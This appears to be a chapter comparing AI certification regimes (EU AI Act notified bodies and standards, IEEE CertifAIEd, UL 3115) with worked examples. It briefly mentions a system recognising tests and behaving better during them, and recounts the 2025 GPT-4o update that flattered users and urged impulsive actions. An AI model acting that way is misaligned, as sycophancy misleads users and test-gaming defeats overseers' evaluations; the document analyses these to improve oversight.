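Where its task requires it, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It finds that almost all the test images come from afternoon matches. It can require further evidence or tests, so Gatewell runs a small trial under floodlights. Because the body finds the trial too small, Annex VII obliges it to carry out adequate tests itself. The body tests 20,000 people at night and gets 60 false alerts, or 0.3 per cent.

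Even a rate this low produces mostly false alerts when few spectators are banned. If an evening match has 30,000 spectators, ten of them banned, and the system catches nine of the ten, it also flags about 0.003 × 30,000 = 90 people who have done nothing wrong. Only 9 of its 99 alerts are correct, or one in eleven. At Gatewell's original rate, 9 of 39 would have been correct, or nearly one in four.

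The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The notified body therefore has to judge whether one correct alert in eleven is appropriate when two stewards check each alert, and another body might reasonably reach a different judgement.

If the false alerts fall mostly on young Black women, and neither the data nor the tests show why, the body can ask for access to the model itself, including its parameters. It must give reasons for its request, and it must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. This arrangement is probably workable for face matching, because outside tests measure error rates well. It is much weaker for a system that can recognise a test and behave better during it, because good test results would suggest that the body did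 not need to examine the model when in fact it should.

If the training data don't meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with them, and Gatewell has to retrain the system before it applies again. If the system meets all the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which means that it has assessed a documented version of the system against a set of requirements. The certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the conclusions, and states any conditions, which for Gatewell might include a minimum level of lighting. Gatewell then signs its declaration and puts the CE marking, followed by the body's number, on the screen that the stewards use.

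Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in an Annex I product. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. Annex VII requires the notified body to audit the quality management system periodically but sets no interval. The body may also retest the certified systems, but doesn't have to. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

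This assessment is much more demanding than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the auditor never has to try the product. But a notified body has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Notified bodies have also missed serious fraud before, as one did at PIP, a French maker of breast implants.

### Harmonised standards

Accuracy would be easier to judge if a standard specified how to measure false alerts and how many are too many. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write such standards for the Act at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, it checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The standard then becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its product as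 meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements for products and left the technical detail to standards.

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over the life of a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". The draft text in *prEN 18286*, from the Greek standards body ELOT, explains that "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers.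 Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers a company's procedures, not how accurately a given system recognises faces.

Gatewell can rely on EN 18286 when the notified body assesses its quality management system, but it can't use the standard to avoid the notified body. The option of internal control depends on standards for the AI system itself, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's announcement lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas that further standards will support. prEN 18285 is meant to help notified bodies make consistent assessments. VDE, a German engineering association, says it is forthcoming and will set out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

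Until the missing standards arrive, every biometrics provider in Gatewell's position needs a notified body to assess its system. Once the standards are complete and the Commission has cited them without restriction, a provider that applies them in full can assess its own system. Progress on standards could therefore reduce third-party checks on face recognition.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI's partly random behaviour, its heavy dependence on data, and the immaturity of methods for evaluating it. A standard for lift cables can specify a load that the cable must hold. But a CV-sorting tool may rank the same applicant differently on two runs, and its error rate among nurses may reveal little about its error rate among welders. The drafters need to specify how many runs to do, on whose CVs, and how much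 variation to accept, and they have little settled practice to draw on.

### Who writes the standards

Once cited, a standard largely determines what an open phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" means in practice, so it matters who drafts it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The complaint relied partly on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

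The European Commission answered that it monitors the drafting closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the joint committee that writes the AI standards, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission doesn't write the standards, and it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that fits the law. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing them, although its staff attend the committee's meetings.

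The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she suggested ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public two days later.

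Technical drafting needs people who build these systems, and most of them work for companies. But if the accuracy standard lets each provider choose its own threshold, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, Gatewell could choose 0.3 per cent, follow the standard and benefit from a legal presumption that its system is accurate enough. Spectators would then have good reason to ask whether someone from the face-recognition industry had drafted that clause. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but by then providers may already be relying on the standard.

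### When the system changes

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The definition also appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

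Some systems keep learning in use, and reassessing them after every adjustment would be impractical. The Act therefore exempts changes to such a system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Suppose Gatewell's system learns from the alerts that stewards confirm or reject. The documentation could state that the system updates itself every month, that the false-alert rate must stay below 0.3 per cent overall and for each group tested, and that Gatewell restores the previous version if an update fails this requirement. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. The certificate then covers versions that mostly did not exist when the notified body did its tests, and its value depends on how well the monthly check works.

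If Gatewell adds a feature that flags angry faces, the system's intended purpose changes and it needs a new assessment. Emotion recognition also has its own code, AIB 0203, which Gatewell's notified body may not hold. Gatewell has to inform the notified body before it buys a better face-matching model from a supplier. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

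The provider of the CV-sorting software has no notified body to inform, so if it replaces the language model inside the software, it decides for itself whether the change affects compliance. It might try to settle the matter early by listing "periodic replacement of the language model" among its planned changes. The exemption for planned changes is written for systems that continue to learn, which hardly describes replacing the model, but the general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw in its initial assessment. Providers will probably argue over whether listing the replacement in advance is enough, and the answer matters a great deal for products built on models that their suppliers replace several times a year.

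### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system once customers are using it, following a plan in the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to set a mandatory template for the plan. In July, the EU replaced that duty with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the monitoring to their own organisation. The change also gives them more room to choose measures on which they do well.

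Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises some AI systems and has powers that no private certifier has. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records, order the company to explain its AI systems and give access to them, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

The Act also deals better than ISO/IEC 42001 with untested behaviour. Suppose Gatewell's system starts flagging people in face paint, which nobody had thought to test. Even if Gatewell has followed every procedure, the false alerts may mean that the system is no longer accurate or robust enough, and the notified body would then have to act on the certificate. But someone has to notice the problem first. The clubs see the alerts and Gatewell collects the data, while the notified body may hear nothing until its next audit.

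### General-purpose models

The CE marking applies to high-risk AI systems. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT has separate obligations under the Act and gets no CE marking as a model, however capable it is. Signing the EU's code of practice for these models doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity either.

A hiring tool built on a general-purpose AI model needs the CE marking, and the tool's provider has to vouch for a system whose main component it did not make. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to giving the provider the information and technical access it needs. The rules differ when a person or company turns an existing general-purpose assistant into a hiring tool. They become the provider, and the assistant's original developer must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give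 access for testing. The developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so developers have a reason to include this restriction in their terms of use. An employer that ignores the restriction would have to assess the tool without the developer's help.

When the same company develops both the model and the system built on it, supervision mostly falls to the AI Office. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission appoints a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer selects it, and the Commission can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. This removes much of the conflict of interest in ordinary certification. Few systems will qualify, though, because AI in Annex I products is generally outside this arrangement and most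 other high-risk systems don't need assessment by a notified body.

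## IEEE CertifAIEd and other ethics labels for AI systems

The EU AI Act probably doesn't require a conformity assessment for Larkfield's billing assistant, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover only the company's management system. If Larkfield wants a mark for the assistant itself, it could apply to an ethics scheme. One of the broadest is CertifAIEd, run by IEEE, the international engineering association that writes the technical standard behind Wi-Fi. IEEE presents the mark as confirmation that a product, service or system meets ethical criteria.

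### Turning a value into criteria

An auditor can't measure dignity or accountability directly, so a certification scheme first has to replace each value with criteria the auditor can check. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traces the steps for fairness. A law requires AI to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to test for it, software tools take the measurements, and a certifier confirms that the system meets the criteria. The paper identifies the lack of standardised assessment procedures as one of several gaps. Without an agreed test, an auditor has to rely on documents and judgement.

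IEEE has criteria for four values: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Volunteers with backgrounds in law, computing, safety and auditing held 16 workshops to write the accountability criteria (IEEE, 2022). They identified five factors that support accountability, such as human oversight, and three that undermine it, such as poor records. For each factor they wrote requirements, a list of acceptable evidence and a scale for scoring it. The accountability specification is not an IEEE standard, and IEEE disclaims any warranty of its accuracy or effectiveness.

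Another of the three harmful factors is rubber stamping, which means following the letter of an ethical requirement while ignoring its spirit. To show that it doesn't do this, a company can submit organisation charts, annual reports, questionnaires from business partners and minutes of board meetings on ethics. A company that does rubber-stamp could also produce most of these without much trouble.

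### From enquiry to mark

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* sets out the four stages of an application for prospective customers. In the enquiry stage, Larkfield meets an assessor (IEEE's word for the auditor), describes how the assistant works, and agrees the scope of the project.

In the next step, ethical profiling, Larkfield and the assessor agree which human values the assistant affects and how strongly. The result determines which of the four sets of criteria apply and how many criteria Larkfield has to meet within each. A low-impact system has to meet the fewest, while a system that is likely to harm people's health, privacy or welfare has to meet all of them. The householder's loss of electricity suggests that the assistant's impact isn't low, though Larkfield might argue that it is because the assistant only answers questions about bills.

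In the assessment stage, Larkfield collects evidence for each criterion. The assessor explains what each criterion means and comments on the evidence. Larkfield then writes a "Case for Ethics", in which it argues, criterion by criterion, that the assistant meets the requirements.

In the last stage, an IEEE-authorised certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material and writes a report, which may suggest improvements. If the certifier is satisfied, Larkfield gets a certificate, the mark and an entry in a registry.

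The assessor works closely with the applicant, so the certifier's separate review is the main safeguard. But Larkfield wrote the case that the certifier reads and chose the evidence for it. None of the four stages, as IEEE describes them, requires anyone to ask the assistant a question.

### Predictable behaviour as a criterion

One of the transparency criteria comes very close to what Larkfield's buyers want to know. IEEE (2022) calls it "Confidence in system behavior" in its transparency specification, and applies it even to low-impact systems. The goal is "complete confidence in total system behavior", which nobody has in a language model. The criterion leads from the value to a score like this:

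| Step | IEEE's specification | Larkfield's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Transparency | Householders know what they are dealing with |
| Goal | Confidence in system behaviour | Householders can rely on the answers |
| Requirement | Consistent and predictable behaviour in various environments | The same advice about disconnection, whatever language the question is in |
| Evidence | User manuals, accuracy figures, logs, audit reports | A user guide, the results of 1,000 test conversations, chat logs |
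| Score | 1 to 5, with 3 usually enough to pass | 3, "meets baseline requirements" |

The requirement is about behaviour, but much of the evidence is second-hand. A manual describes how Larkfield expects the assistant to behave. The accuracy figure is better evidence, but it covers only the kinds of question Larkfield tested, and the specification sets no minimum accuracy.

The logs could be much more useful. IEEE requires the system to log the outcome of every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. An assessor who searched them for questions about disconnection might well find the wrong advice about the payment plan, but a new product has no logs from real use.

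The assessor then scores the evidence for each requirement, and the overall score combines these results. IEEE suggests a higher pass mark where the risk is particularly high. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a given accuracy figure deserves a 2 or a 3.

A CertifAIEd assessor who gives Larkfield a 3 has found its manuals, figures and logs good enough, but may never have seen the assistant answer a householder. *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates what certification shows when it says that CertifAIEd confirms a system operates predictably and consistently.

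### Vienna's email sorter

IEEE first tried the scheme on a real system in Vienna in 2021. Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utility group, had developed a program that sorts customers' emails. Its energy company receives more than 1,000 a day, and sorting them into about 15 categories took a person the whole working day. The program now does the sorting, and a member of staff then reads and answers each email. When the program makes a mistake, the email presumably goes to the wrong team and the customer waits longer.

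Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, described the assessment in an article for IEEE. Five IEEE experts rated how likely the program was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. The company therefore had to provide evidence on 43 accountability criteria, which ranged from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference", but didn't have to meet the sets on transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy.

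The company's Case for Ethics was 150 pages long. The evidence included technical documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes and organisation charts. Slides published by Digital Austria (2022) also list results of data analysis. The experts commented on every criterion, suggested improvements and concluded that the program deserved certification.

Some of this evidence probably came from the company's own tests, but Schabus describes no test by the IEEE experts and gives no error rate. The experts could easily have run the program on 1,000 emails it had never seen and counted its mistakes, because the company had several hundred thousand that staff had already sorted by hand. Schabus found the experts' comments useful and expected later assessments to be easier, but he doesn't mention any change to the program as a result.

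Later descriptions made the certificate sound broader than it was. IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark, although the experts had assessed only one email sorter at a city-owned company. Wiener Stadtwerke tells the public that the scheme is meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more", but the experts had left out the criteria for both transparency and privacy. On its current site, IEEE quotes a city official who gives data security and data protection as the reasons for seeking certification. Each statement is defensible on its own, but a resident who read all three would probably think that IEEE had used its privacy criteria to check how the email sorter protects personal data.

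IEEE has since added a weaker mark. A licensed assessor can give a product a "basic review" and use the logo "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. The company pays $499 a year for a registry listing, and can upgrade to full certification for a one-off $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE also certifies individuals who pass an exam. A buyer who sees the CertifAIEd name therefore has to find out whether it refers to a certified product, a product with a basic review, or a certified employee.

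### A financial pilot in Canada

*Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) proposes third-party certification of individual AI systems as a stopgap until regulation catches up with the technology. It draws partly on a pilot in the financial industry. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit with corporate members, has worked on at least two financial systems. One was an automated lending system at an institution that the institute's *RAI Certification Program White Paper* does not name. Much more information is public about the other, which the institute assessed at ATB Financial in Alberta in 2023.

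The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes its assessment of an ATB system that suggests to staff what to discuss next with a customer. The institute adapted its scheme to the system, sent ATB a list of questions and controls, and reviewed and scored the answers and supporting documents. Fairly AI helped test the controls that needed extra expertise. The institute then granted a provisional certificate. The paper doesn't report how many controls Fairly AI tested or what the tests found, so the certificate seems to have depended mostly on documents.

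The pilot also tested the scheme itself. The institute removed or changed about five of roughly 100 questions, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). It also had to work out which controls should apply to this system and what range of performance was acceptable. The institute had written the scheme and also acted as assessor, because it had a testing partner but no formal auditor. It did not coach ATB during the pilot, but ATB was a member and had built its responsible-AI practice with the institute's support, so the institute was assessing work it had helped to shape.

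The accounting firm EY separately assessed ATB against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The hardest part for both was checking whether they had found all the AI in use, including models inside purchased software. A certificate for a single system avoids that difficulty but leaves every other system unexamined.

The pilot also provides a little evidence about conduct. The Standards Council of Canada compared ATB's scores on the Canadian government's impact-assessment tool before and after the work on the draft standard. It reported a potential link between certification and a better ability to identify and reduce risks. The pilot covered one company and had no comparison group, so the result is only suggestive.

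### A trial scheme that tests more

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme they developed with the Swiss certifier CertX that relies much more on testing. From 38 standards, laws and guidelines, they derived 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", the actions an applicant takes to meet the objectives. For instance, to meet the objective of defining performance metrics, an applicant chooses suitable metrics, justifies the choice and states what performance it expects.

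Technical tests are another means of compliance. The researchers identified 95 methods for assessing models and selected 50 of them, along with 35 metrics, to try out. They chose these partly by running time and the computing power required.

The workflow was tested on two image-recognition systems, one for classifying skin lesions and one for detecting vehicles on construction sites. The scheme tests reliability on ordinary inputs, inputs with larger disturbances, and inputs outside the system's intended use. For the skin system, these might be a clear photograph of a mole, a badly lit one, and a photograph of a tattoo. The software repeats the tests whenever the developer changes the code or the data. A certifier could use the new results to keep a certificate up to date, which neither IEEE's Case for Ethics nor ATB's questionnaire answers can do.

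The paper demonstrates the tools but reports no scores or certificate for either system. The scheme also doesn't yet cover fairness or privacy, which are among the most obviously ethical subjects. Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency, where they could automate more of the work, and plan to add the other two later. They note that no measure of fairness is universally accepted. The scheme can therefore test whether the skin system copes with a badly lit photograph, but not yet whether it works equally well on dark skin. The researchers also expect large language models to need new requirements and methods, which would rule out Larkfield's assistant for now.

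A commercial scheme can include testing by an outside laboratory. In South Korea, applicants for the AI+ mark undergo an audit of their quality management, and a separate testing agency measures the accuracy of their models. Shin and colleagues compared AI+ with CertifAIEd and two other schemes and found that they had few test items or procedures in common. In most cases, the certifier and the client agreed on what to test.

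Researchers are still working on the basic design of such assessments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tried a new framework on one tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. The research team ran both trials itself, then asked practitioners whether the framework seemed usable.

### Three other designs

Fairly Trained certifies only that a developer trained a generative model without using unlicensed copyrighted work. The developer may use public-domain and openly licensed works, but it can't rely on the American doctrine of fair use. Fairly Trained reviews the developer's written description of its training data. Ed Newton-Rex launched the non-profit in January 2024, after leaving the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. Nine companies, most of them in music, held certificates at the launch, and Fairly Trained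 certified its first language model two months later.

Cihon and colleagues observe that schemes for a specific niche tend to achieve their purpose better. A songwriter who objects to unlicensed training can learn from this mark whether a model was trained that way, provided the developer's description of its training data is complete. A developer that left out a dataset might still pass. The mark also does not cover how the model behaves.

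VDE SPEC 90012, published by VDE in 2022, grades AI systems from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge, with separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each of these values has a set of criteria, and the answers to questions under each criterion determine the grade. There is no overall pass mark, so buyers can set their own requirements. A hospital, for example, could insist on an A for privacy but accept a C for transparency. The grades are only as trustworthy as the person who assigns them, and a manufacturer that grades its own product has an interest in giving it an A. VDE has since worked with IEEE and the French association Positive AI on a joint specification, so the graded label and CertifAIEd may converge.

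Singapore's AI Verify produces a report on an AI system without passing or failing it. A government agency introduced AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software in 2023. A company runs the software on its own AI system to test fairness, explainability and robustness, and answers questions about its procedures for the other principles. The agency warns that a tested system may still be risky or biased. The first version could not test generative AI, but in 2024 the foundation that maintains AI Verify released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models. In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with outside testers, which partly addresses the weakness that companies otherwise test themselves.

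### Whether anyone can certify ethics

A sceptic could argue that all this is misconceived, because values conflict and the right balance between them depends on the situation. CertifAIEd's transparency criteria, for example, require Larkfield to log the outcome of every input. The logs would contain householders' debts and perhaps their illnesses, so privacy is a good reason to delete them soon. A householder contesting a disconnection wants Larkfield to keep a full record, while her neighbour, who mentioned his dialysis machine, may want his deleted tomorrow, and no test can establish how long Larkfield ought to keep the logs.

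The usual reply is that a certifier only has to attest that a system meets stated criteria, not settle such questions. A Fairtrade certifier can likewise confirm that a buyer paid the minimum price without proving that the price is just. Criteria can also address conflicts between values. The accountability evidence that IEEE accepts includes documented reasons for "choices and compromises". If Larkfield decides to keep logs for 90 days, a certifier can check that it recorded its reasons and that it deletes the logs on day 91. Ethical profiling is meant to account for context, since a billing assistant and an exam grader affect different values.

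I think this reply works well for Fairly Trained, where the criterion and the claim are almost the same, but it is less convincing for CertifAIEd.

Most of the ethical judgement goes into choosing the criteria and deciding which ones apply. The assessor and the applicant agree on the ethical profile. IEEE counts end users among the stakeholders but gives them no part in this decision at any of its four stages. In Vienna, five experts decided that accountability mattered most for the email sorter, and Schabus doesn't mention asking any customers, some of whom might have chosen privacy.

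Stated criteria also help only people who can read them. The accountability specification contains the first of two levels of criteria. A reader considering the framework asked in a comment under Schabus's article what the 26 values and 43 criteria were.

IEEE's descriptions of the mark vary a good deal. In its accountability specification, IEEE concedes that certification "cannot cover every potential eventuality" and becomes less effective over time without updates. On its European site, it says product certification assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is mainly a claim about procedures. But in its brochure, it tells companies that the mark indicates to people that a product "supports their autonomy and freedoms". That is a claim about how the product affects people in use, and a certifier who has read only a Case for Ethics cannot justify it.

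VDE's grades and AI Verify's reports show conflicts between values more openly, because a reader can see weak privacy beside strong transparency and decide which matters more. That suits a hospital's purchasing department, but a householder with a disconnection notice is unlikely to study five grades before typing a question.

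## UL's AI safety certificate and the problem of product updates

Larkfield changes its assistant every few weeks, so a certificate for version 3.2 may describe a product that no longer exists by the time a buyer reads it. UL Solutions, an American safety-testing company, sells a product certificate for AI with contract terms that address this problem.

UL has put its mark on goods such as tree lights and toaster cords for more than 120 years. Brady (2026) reports in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* that the mark goes on about 22 billion products a year. A toaster cord changes little after it leaves the factory, so a finding about it can stay true for a long time, but updates can change software after it has been certified.

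### What UL assesses

The requirements are in UL 3115, which UL Solutions published on 31 October 2025. It is an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria that UL writes itself where no UL standard exists yet. UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company can revise an outline quickly, which is useful in a fast-moving field.

UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* groups the requirements under three headings. The technical requirements cover reliability, risk management, quality management and functional safety. UL's chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, illustrated functional safety to Brady by saying that turning on a car's radio must not slam on the brakes. The ethical requirements cover bias and privacy, and the governance requirements cover data, documentation and how the company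 manages the product over its life. Human oversight and transparency apply across these headings. UL's examples of suitable products include customer-service applications built on large language models, so Larkfield could apply.

UL first agrees on the scope and intended use with the client and works out which requirements apply. It then reviews the user interface, the client's quality and risk management, and the evidence from design and testing. The last stage can include "remediation support". UL also sells advice on AI development, which certifiers of AI management systems are not allowed to give their clients. UL declines to consult for medical-device makers when it acts as their notified body, but it advertises AI advice and AI certification on the same page.

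On 12 March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certified products: an energy management system for data centres from Qcells, and Omniconn Platform 4.0, which runs smart buildings. The Qcells certificate covers only one AI component of the system, according to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*. The component studies weather forecasts, electricity prices and demand, and proposes an energy plan. An operator has to approve the plan before it affects any equipment, whereas Larkfield's householders get their answers without anyone reviewing them first.

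UL's accounts of the evidence don't quite match. In a May 2026 interview, Slone said that UL was delivering the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing, but also that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The Qcells case study lists document review, an audit of whether Qcells followed its documented processes, product demonstrations, tests performed by Qcells, and stress tests. Most likely, Qcells ran the tests while UL watched or read the results. Having UL watch makes results harder to fake, but doesn't add tests that the developer hadn't thought of. The definition of "intended" behaviour also came largely from Qcells's own design documents and risk assessment.

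UL describes the finding in two ways. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* presents the assessment as a judgement on whether a product is safe for its intended use. Slone says, more carefully, that certification means a product met defined requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use case.

### The service terms

Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), last updated on 20 February, a certificate is valid for three years. UL carries out surveillance every year to confirm that the client has adequate processes and procedures to keep the product in line with the requirements. UL therefore assesses the product at the start and mostly the procedures after that. By its second year, Larkfield's certificate would depend on much the same kind of evidence as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though buyers would still see a product mark.

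The clause on changes is meant to close this gap. Larkfield must notify UL of any change to the product, and of other changes that could affect conformity, such as a new owner or a move of development from Leeds to Porto. UL then decides whether the change needs further assessment, which Larkfield pays for. If Larkfield doesn't report a product change, the certificate is no longer valid and Larkfield must stop using the mark. This is much stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets Larkfield decide whether a change is significant.

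The terms don't define a change, though, or set a deadline for UL's decision. They also don't expressly require Larkfield to hold back an update until UL has decided. Larkfield may not use the mark on a product that deviates from the description in UL's files, so a cautious company would wait, but a less cautious one could release the update without reporting it and keep displaying the mark. Its certificate would be invalid, but neither UL nor any buyer would know.

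UL can also inspect sites unannounced and is entitled to the client's information about how the product performs in the field. Larkfield must keep a record of every complaint, show it to UL on request, and tell UL promptly if it learns that the assistant could create a substantial hazard to users. These clauses give UL access to data from use, which is the most relevant evidence, if UL asks for it and reads it.

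UL's advertising rules allow a client to mention UL when it promotes the certified product, but not to state or imply that UL endorses, certifies or guarantees that product. UL's own announcement is hard to reconcile with this. Its headline refers to "First Certifications", and it quotes a Qcells executive who says the certification shows that collaboration between people and AI agents on energy "can be safe and is ready for data center operations". Certification also doesn't extend to a larger product that contains the certified one, so a teddy bear that uses certified speech software is not itself certified.

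Finally, UL caps its liability at the fees and expenses the client has paid. If Larkfield pays £40,000 and a careless assessment later costs it a £2 million contract, it can recover at most £40,000 from UL. There is a reasonable case for the cap, since UL doesn't design or run the assistant, and a certifier that insured all its clients' products would have to charge far more. But it means UL's main reason to be careful is its reputation, though that is worth a lot to a company with its mark on billions of products.

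### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, predates UL 3115. The update is still a good test of UL's terms because OpenAI published an unusually full account of it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

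The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it looked at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
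| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

No test required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

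OpenAI's early explanation was that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

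If ChatGPT had held a UL certificate, OpenAI would have had to report the update, and UL might have asked for the test results. The file would have contained good evaluation results, evidence that users liked the update and perhaps a note about tone. A reviewer relying on that file would probably have approved the update, unless UL required a sycophancy test or the reviewer took the testers' unease more seriously than OpenAI did. UL's next annual surveillance would most likely have come after OpenAI had noticed, corrected and documented the problem.

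OpenAI changed its process in response to the public failure, not to a certifier's finding. It committed to adding pre-launch tests for sycophancy, letting behaviour problems block a release, and giving more weight to what its testers notice.

### Changes without a new version

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix altered how ChatGPT behaved without any retraining of the model. Larkfield could change its assistant's behaviour in several ways while the label still reads "version 3.2":

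- It edits the system prompt to ask for shorter answers, and the assistant stops mentioning that a payment plan lapses after a missed instalment.
- It gives the assistant a new tool that sets up payment plans. Where the assistant used to give wrong advice, it can now also make a wrong transaction.
- The assistant retrieves an energy supplier's disconnection policy before it answers. The supplier rewrites the page and leaves an old paragraph in, and the assistant starts quoting last year's rule.
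- Larkfield rents its language model from a developer through a programming interface. The developer updates the model, and every answer may change although Larkfield has altered nothing.

Stored information about users can also affect how a product behaves, so two people using the same version may see somewhat different behaviour. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The way people use a product can also change even if the software doesn't. OpenAI noticed that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and it had not been testing primarily for that use.

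UL's reporting requirement clearly covers the new prompt and the new tool. The supplier's policy page is harder to classify, because it affects the answers but isn't part of Larkfield's software. The rented model is the most awkward case, because the terms require Larkfield to direct its subcontractors to cooperate with UL, but a large AI developer has little reason to take directions from one small customer. Larkfield also can't report an update it hasn't noticed. Larkfield loses its certificate through no fault of its own if UL applies the clause strictly, but if UL is lenient, a model update, which is the largest change, can go unassessed.

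### Reassessing every change

The simplest rule would be to reassess the product after each change. Suppose Larkfield replaces its language model four times a year, edits the system prompt twice a week and refreshes the retrieved data every day. That makes 4 + 104 + 365 = 473 changes a year. If each reassessment took a reviewer two days, Larkfield would have to pay for 946 days of review a year, the work of about four full-time people, compared with 11.5 days for its first ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

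Delay may be a worse problem than cost. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to wait for a certifier before changing the system prompt on Sunday night, while people kept using the sycophantic version. The rule would need exceptions for urgent fixes and for reverting to a version the certifier has already assessed. Developers would also have a reason to submit small repairs in batches, which would leave known faults in place for longer and make it harder to tell which repair caused a new problem.

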